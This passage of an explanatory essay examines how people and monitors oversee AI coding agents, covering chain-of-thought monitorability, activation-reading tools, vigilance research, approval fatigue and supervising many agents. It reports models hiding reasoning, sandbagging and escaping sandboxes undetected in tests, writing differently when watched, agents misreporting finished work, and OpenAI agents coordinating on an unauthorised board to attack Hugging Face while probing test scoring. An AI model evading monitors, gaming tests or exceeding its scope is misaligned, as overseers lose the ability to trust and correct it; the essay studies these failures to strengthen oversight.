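Looping may help with such questions more than the added depth suggests. Suppose an ordinary network works out in its 50th layer that the city is Belgrade, but the name of the airport is stored in the 20th. The activations have already passed that layer, so the model can't retrieve the name until its next token. A second loop would take the activations through the 20th layer again. This is a hypothesis. Pachocki says chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.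 Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

Like Astra, Claude models have improved at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

### What a reader of the chain of thought can miss

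A checker who reads everything a model writes may still miss reasoning that shaped the answer. In the refund example, the agent might notice that the tax report uses the refund amount, wrongly conclude that some other function converts it back to euros, and go on to the next file. Those steps could fit between one token and the next, so the log would not show them to the programmer.

She could still find the fault in the code, because unwritten reasoning doesn't affect a check of the finished work. A proof that Lean accepts is valid even if the model never explained how it found it. Unwritten reasoning is a bigger problem when people need to know why an agent acted, for example whether it skipped a file by oversight or on purpose. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank,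 told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text and infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

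OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning its behaviour more often matched what its developers intended. Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

Both findings can be true, but the first makes the second harder to confirm. A model that reveals less in its reasoning could be flagged less often without behaving any better. Its actions are more convincing evidence, since an agent that stays within its permissions does so regardless of what it writes.

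The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned in May 2026 that such a decline was likely. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*. AISI's summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace reasoning in text.

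AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system as monitorable to the degree that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By December AISI had measurements of monitorability, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

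凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The article also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

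In a third experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can access. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, but the model still refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

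These tests show what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their written reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. That fits the argument from depth, since a model has to write down at least part of a plan with many dependent steps. But an agent can do a little unwritten reasoning before every token, and nobody has established how much harm it could do that way without a longer plan.

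Models may also write differently when they detect that they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The reasoning a checker reads during a test may therefore differ from what the model would write in normal use.

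### Reading the activations instead

If a model's written reasoning is incomplete, people can try to read its activations. This is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work, but has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the concern that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down.

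*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. It uses two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One describes the activations at a given point, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

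Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined it with the tool and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test although its text never mentioned one. The team supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

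The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can read well and still be wrong, as long as the second model can rebuild the activations from it. Since both models began as copies of the one under study, they may also share its blind spots.

A simpler method, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that are active at each layer. For the airport question, it might show the inventor's name at an intermediate layer even though the model writes only the element. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that picked out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present this as early work.

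Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also give people more to read. If a tool wrote 50 words about each of 1,000 tokens, a person reading 238 words a minute would need three and a half hours to finish. In practice, people can read the descriptions for only a few tokens, and another program has to choose which ones.

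## Sustained attention over many checks

A person who reads descriptions of a model's activations for three and a half hours will probably be less alert at the end than at the start. The work is also uneventful because most of what a checker reads contains no fault. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people cope with such work, and researchers have recently begun to measure this in people who supervise coding agents.

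### Watching for a rare signal

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on this kind of work, the airmen missed more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had strong reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

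In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of its movements were signals, and observers had to report each one. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

Observers' accuracy in spotting skips fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, it could begin within the first few minutes.

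The half-hour break restored performance completely. In another group, observers received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft and was told to be on high alert while it crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. Mackworth could also reduce the decline by telling people how well they were doing, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research. Interrupting a checker therefore seems to work better than telling her beforehand to be careful.

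Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, which would lower their d′, the measure also used in the n-back tests. Or they may become more reluctant to report a signal. Suppose an observer with a d′ of 2 reports 84% of the skips and wrongly reports 16% of the ordinary steps. If she becomes so cautious that she wrongly reports only about 2% of ordinary steps, she will catch 50% of the skips, although she can tell the two apart as well as before.

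Experiments in the 1960s supported both explanations, and Klein and Feltmate describe a third. Observers may look away or daydream for a while, and during that time they report nothing, right or wrong. Statistically, these lapses are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two explanations. The remedy depends on the cause. A checker whose mind has wandered needs a break or an interruption, while one who has become too reluctant to object may only need to hear about the consequences of missing an error.

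Observers miss more signals when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. A programmer who answers an agent's requests would probably miss fewer dangerous ones if fewer requests came per hour, even if the same share were dangerous.

These results come mostly from dull laboratory tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites evidence that the decline may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters so much to them.

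### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even in material such as code, which stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, unlike a skipped step that is over in a second. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, untrained people looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

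Kunar and colleagues describe two changes behind this result. When people expect to find nothing, they give up sooner on each image and want more evidence before they say something is there. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stays about the same.

This can be a sensible response for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs contain an error and a reviewer has a d′ of 2. Sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so she makes the fewest mistakes overall if she objects only when the signs of an error are more than 99 times as likely in a faulty output as in a sound one. Following this rule, she catches about 10% of the errors. Approving everything without looking would be right 99% of the time. If missing an error is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, under the best policy she would catch 84% of the errors and question 16% of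 the sound outputs.

The time a checker spends can be analysed in the same way. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each further minute is worth less than the one before. Let q be the share of outputs with an error, κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost if it slips through. The checker loses the least time overall by checking each output for

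V = κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ)

minutes, or not at all if this is negative. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, she should spend about 12 minutes on each output if 10% contain errors, but only 50 seconds if 1% do. In both cases 0.85% of outputs end up with an undetected error. But if she believes that the rate is 1% when it is really 10%, she will spend 50 seconds on each and let errors through in 8.5% of them. A series of good results can create that belief, for instance when an agent moves from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones.

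Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work over many months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than twice their miss rate when half of the cases had cancer.

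The effect can be much stronger for particular kinds of target. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's errors are probably similar, in that mistakes in general may be fairly common while any one kind, such as a function that returns cents instead of euros, is very rare.

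Some misses in the laboratory may be slips of the hand, since people who have pressed "absent" a hundred times may press it again before they can stop themselves. Such slips are less likely to explain missed cancers, but they could easily affect someone who approves an agent's commands with a single key.

Researchers have found the effect hard to remove. Slowing people down didn't help in earlier experiments, but having two people search the same image did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the remedies in a series of experiments by Wolfe's group worked. People were given short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether they had been right. This also raised the number of false alarms.

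Kunar and colleagues tried changing people's motivation. They showed students and other volunteers 500 mammograms, 20 of them with a cancer. Regardless of their real performance, some volunteers heard after each block that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than volunteers who heard nothing, but they raised more false alarms and their d′ did not improve. When other volunteers received false feedback about both kinds of error, their misses didn't fall. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce misses. Each condition had only 20 people, none of them trained to read mammograms.

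Better agents may still leave fewer errors undetected overall. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed tools in 3.5% of all images when tools were common and in 0.3% when they were rare. But a reviewer who caught 93% of an early agent's errors may catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes between basketball players in a video. Most counted accurately, but many didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

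Trafton Drew and colleagues repeated this with radiologists. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* describes the study, in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans, which show the body in thin slices, for suspicious lumps in the lungs. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to a few of the slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, as did all of the untrained people who did the same task.

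*Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five papers on the problem in radiology. Some of them used findings that mattered for the patient, such as a large breast mass, so the objection that radiologists are right to ignore a harmless cartoon gorilla because it isn't a lump doesn't apply to them. The paper also mentions that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are less likely to notice others in the same image.

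Whether expertise helps seems to depend on the task. Skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the video more often than beginners, and the radiologists did slightly better than the untrained group. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* also presents evidence that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse.

A code reviewer can make the same mistake. If an agent says its change fixes refund rounding, the reviewer will probably look for rounding errors and may miss a line that sends customers' addresses to an outside server. Finding a rounding error could make her even less likely to notice that line.

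### Approving dangerous commands

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people then tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. This model judges each risky action and blocks it if it looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user asked for.

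Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only the text had changed, so approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

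The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow from that:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

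Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This drop resembles the vigilance decrement, and the rarity of dangerous commands may have contributed. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to plant the command.

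Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate. The testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so frequent breaks would have left most of the problem in place.

Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. People guarding their own files might be more careful, though the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should also have made them more careful. The results also leave out how many harmless commands each side stopped, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

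Anthropic's earlier tests of the classifier partly fill that gap. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, but it let through 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

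Data from real use agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose the mode themselves, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the gap.

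### Where to ask for a person's judgement

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. The evidence that people are careless comes from the planted commands, because careful checking could also produce a low rejection rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect checker would approve 99.9% of commands, and most of the 3% that users reject are probably harmless.

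The 39% shows that people engage with plans and are willing to reject them, which useful checking requires. It doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something.

One reason for the difference may be the amount of information on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval. Plans and side-by-side views of changed files give the user the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show only a raw one-line command. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

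That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of agents that had damaged or mishandled people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. Some reports fell into both groups.

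Many people have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and for nearly all of them the rule was broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with no permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating such habits as a sign of trust, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

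These figures suggest that people should make fewer decisions, with more information for each. A programmer could review the agent's plan at the start and the finished change at the end, with an automatic check on the routine commands in between. The few irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer database, could still wait for her approval. If these requests were rare and looked different from ordinary ones, the interruptions might also help her stay attentive, as they did for Mackworth's observers.

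Reviewing the plan is not enough, since an agent may depart from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still exceed the scope of the task, and that they look for another route when a user denies a request. In the refund example, the plan might have read only "store refund amounts in cents", which is reasonable. The fault came from a file the agent forgot, which no plan would have listed.

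### Confident reviewers who miss the defect

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people find faults in finished work when nothing signals a problem. Thirty-six programmers, mostly with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and contained a defect that made the checks fail in the other two. The programmers were told that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

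In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this bug. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see at once that the total was not zero.

The participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful tasks and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing defects after finding them, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough for the unsuccessful tasks.

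Very few participants simply accepted the code, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages, because many participants ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen. These participants needed a better idea of what could be wrong, and more checking of the same kind would not have helped them.

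The participants rarely knew when they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the study, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers how sure they were. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful, since those ratings averaged 3.49 for missed defects and 4.14 for fixed ones.

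A larger study also found misplaced confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are testable statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. If half of all assertions are correct and each judgement is yes or no, a programmer's approval raises the probability that an assertion is correct only from 50% to about 59%. Adding a plain-language explanation did not help overall.

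Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defective task came directly after one in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have been enough to make them less careful again.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive. It rests on very few people, with only six in the group that had a correct task in between, and a few different outcomes would have changed it. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Over the whole study, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

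The improvement between the two halves was clearer. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half, then saw how their solutions had performed, and fixed 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. Practice may explain part of the gain, since there was no comparison group that didn't see their results. Still, the gain fits Mackworth's finding that feedback helps, and it suggests that a company should tell its reviewers about the defects they let through.

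The study probably understates how carefully people check work that matters to them. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have given a serious one more attention. But each task involved a single function, and a reviewer of an agent's real work has far more code to search.

### Where models stay alert and where they don't

Anthropic's classifier stopped dangerous commands at the same rate no matter how long the session had lasted. A model does not get bored or sleepy, and a developer can start each check with an empty context window, so the thousandth check begins the same way as the first. Mackworth's observers needed a half-hour break from watching the clock to get the same fresh start.

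Within a single long answer, however, models can lose accuracy in a way that looks like fatigue. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading models of the time could repeat one simple operation many times, such as replacing letters in a string according to a rule. For every model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would have if errors were independent, and it collapsed around a certain length. An AI reviewer inspecting 500 items may therefore do better with ten lists of 50 than with one long list.

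The causes are different from human tiredness. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses declining attention to the prompt as one of three warning signs that a long answer is deteriorating. It tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones. Wang and Sun found that older material in a long context can also crowd out current material.

Like people, AI models can fail to report unexpected objects when given a narrow task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tested four models on medical images to which the researchers had added a disc or a star. When told to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the models mentioned the disc 67% to 96% of the time. When told to count the pairs of ribs carefully, they mentioned it between 0% and 70% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never mentioned the star when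 counting but nearly always did when describing. The models were able to report the objects, so the narrow instruction must have suppressed the report. A developer can address this by running the same model twice, once with the specific question and once with an open one, which is much easier than asking a radiologist to read every scan twice.

An AI reviewer can also check less when it is told that errors are rare. Lijo had a model check short business briefs, each with nine figures, against the companies' official filings. When the instructions gave one-tenth of the true error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. The study tested only one model, and the model's instructions spelled out the costs of checking and of errors, so other AI reviewers may behave differently.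 The missed errors did not depend on how long the model had been working, and restarting it would not have prevented them, because the wrong error rate was in the instructions.

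## Supervising many agents at once

In most of the attention studies, people watched one stream of work. A programmer who runs several agents also has to move between streams. Suppose the programmer at the online shop has one agent changing refunds, another rebuilding the search page and three more on other jobs. Each time she turns to an agent, she has to recall what she asked for, what it has done since and what she decided earlier.

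### Switching tasks and keeping track

In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Julien Danjou, who runs a company with the help of many agents, cites researcher Gloria Mark's finding that people took more than twenty minutes to return fully to a task after an interruption. They usually worked on two other tasks in between, so the figure includes more than the time needed to refocus. Danjou also mentions Sophie Leroy's finding that part of a person's attention stays on the task they have just left.

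In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich divide the work of returning to a robot into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation is probably the part that most limits how many robots one person can run, however capable the robots are.

Situation awareness is psychologists' term for understanding a situation well. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes its three levels as perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. In the refund example, the programmer perceives that a function has changed, understands that it now returns cents, and foresees that the tax report will be wrong. People can lose situation awareness when they are overloaded,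 or when they are bored because the automation needs little help.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots or agents that one person can keep running. Neglect time is how long each one works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich's formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If coding agents each work alone for 20 minutes and then need 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one programmer can supervise, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While one agent works, the programmer can spend 5 minutes on each of the other four.

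Longer independent work raises this number only if the time needed for review grows more slowly than the work. The table shows the fan-out under three assumptions about attention:

| Independent work | Always 5 minutes | A quarter of the working time | 2 minutes plus 15% of the working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 minutes | 17 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 8 hours | 97 | 5 | 7.5 |

If review takes a fixed share r of the agent's working time, fan-out is 1 + 1/r however long the agent works. In the last column, it cannot exceed 7.7. Work that a proof checker can verify may be close to the first column, while code that someone has to read line by line is closer to the second.

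A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. If each agent took 40 minutes on the same job instead of 20, fan-out would rise from 5 to 9, but the programmer would still complete 12 reviews an hour. Faster agents lower the fan-out and, as Danjou puts it, reach his desk sooner.

The agents may also differ in how long they can be left alone (their neglect time) and how long they take to review. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. For example, one person can't supervise both an agent that needs attention every 5 minutes and one whose review takes 10 minutes.

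### When several agents need attention together

With a fan-out of 5, the programmer is busy every minute and each agent finishes just as she becomes free. Real agents finish at irregular times. Suppose the working and review times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes, following an exponential distribution. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

| Agents | Share of time the programmer is busy | Average wait for her attention |
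|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should run at most four agents. She needs some spare time to think and to notice problems that no agent has reported.

Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula:

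fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A wait of 6.2 minutes reduces the result from 5 to 2.8. Waiting here includes both the time a robot spends in a queue while the person helps another one and the time it needs help without the person realising it.

In one experiment, twelve people, most of whom had military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions. A drone waited 35 seconds on average in a queue for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Dealing with a problem took 82 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the time drones spent waiting or being helped in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

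Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The cut was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

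The long unnoticed waits are the more worrying result for people who supervise coding agents. An agent that stops to ask a question loses only time, but one that has misunderstood its task may keep working without any sign that it needs attention.

### Experiments with robots and drones

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had students race to find targets in a simulated maze. Each student had 18 robots, more than anyone could manage. On average, students kept 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles and 5.1 when they planned a way around them. With planning robots, the average rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, lowered it from 5.1 to 4.0.

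The experiment also indirectly measures the effort of switching between robots. Each bouncing robot took about 40% more of the students' effort when they kept about 4.4 active than when faster robots reduced that number to 1.6. Olsen and Wood attribute the difference to monitoring the robots and switching between them.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed experiments in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 vehicles. When software handled some of the navigation and the person approved each action it proposed, one person could usually control four or five vehicles. People controlled 8 to 12 only when the software could act unless someone vetoed it, or when it handled all the navigation.

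Part of that increase came from giving up checks. In one of the experiments, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and more attacks hit things that were not targets. The review also describes the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, which gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor operator training also contributed.

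One person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, based on field exercises in which a commander completed missions but often crossed the overload threshold. According to Oregon State University, commanders chose a "play" for the robots, as a quarterback does, and made small adjustments. A play works like a chunk in working memory because the commander has to think about only a few groups. This method suits giving orders better than checking, because a fault in one robot may not show in the group's progress.

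### What developers report

Most of the evidence on coding agents is about how the work feels. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said agents reduced their workload. But 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, and about as many said the same of reviewing code they had not written. Half of the respondents reported a lower workload but also rated at least five supervision activities very or extremely demanding, so agents apparently took over much of the work and left people with some of its hardest parts.

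In the same survey, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. A supervisor who relies on status messages to decide which agents need attention will therefore miss some that do.

Running several agent sessions at once is already routine for some people. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers at one research organisation, ten of whom had done this more than 30 times. It recruited people with this experience, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is.

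Some practitioners have reported their own limits. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, puts his at three or four agents, depending on the complexity of the work. He says three well-reviewed agents give him more usable code than six he only half supervises. Danjou manages about half a dozen on a good day. The programmer Simon Willison once ran six, all with the same instructions for similar projects, and quotes another developer who runs three to eight. Willison also describes losing track of an entire feature he had built the day before.

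These reports come from enthusiastic users, none of whom measured how many errors got through. The numbers of agents they report are close to the four or five drones in the earlier experiments, but that is weak confirmation. Danjou knew the drone research when he wrote, and a handful of windows is also about as many as fit comfortably on a screen.

### Teams of a thousand agents

Companies now run far more agents at once than one person can supervise. Willison describes an experiment by the software company Cursor, in which hundreds of agents spent nearly a week building a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, and another agent judged after each cycle whether the project was finished. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If each person could supervise 5 agents, that search would have needed about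 190 supervisors at a time. A few people may be enough if they only check the final candidates, but they would then know little about what each agent did.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved even more agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test.

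Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. If each transcript were one million tokens long, one person reading 238 words a minute would need about 34 working years to read them all.

The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow an idea from one transcript to the next. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much was missing, they looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

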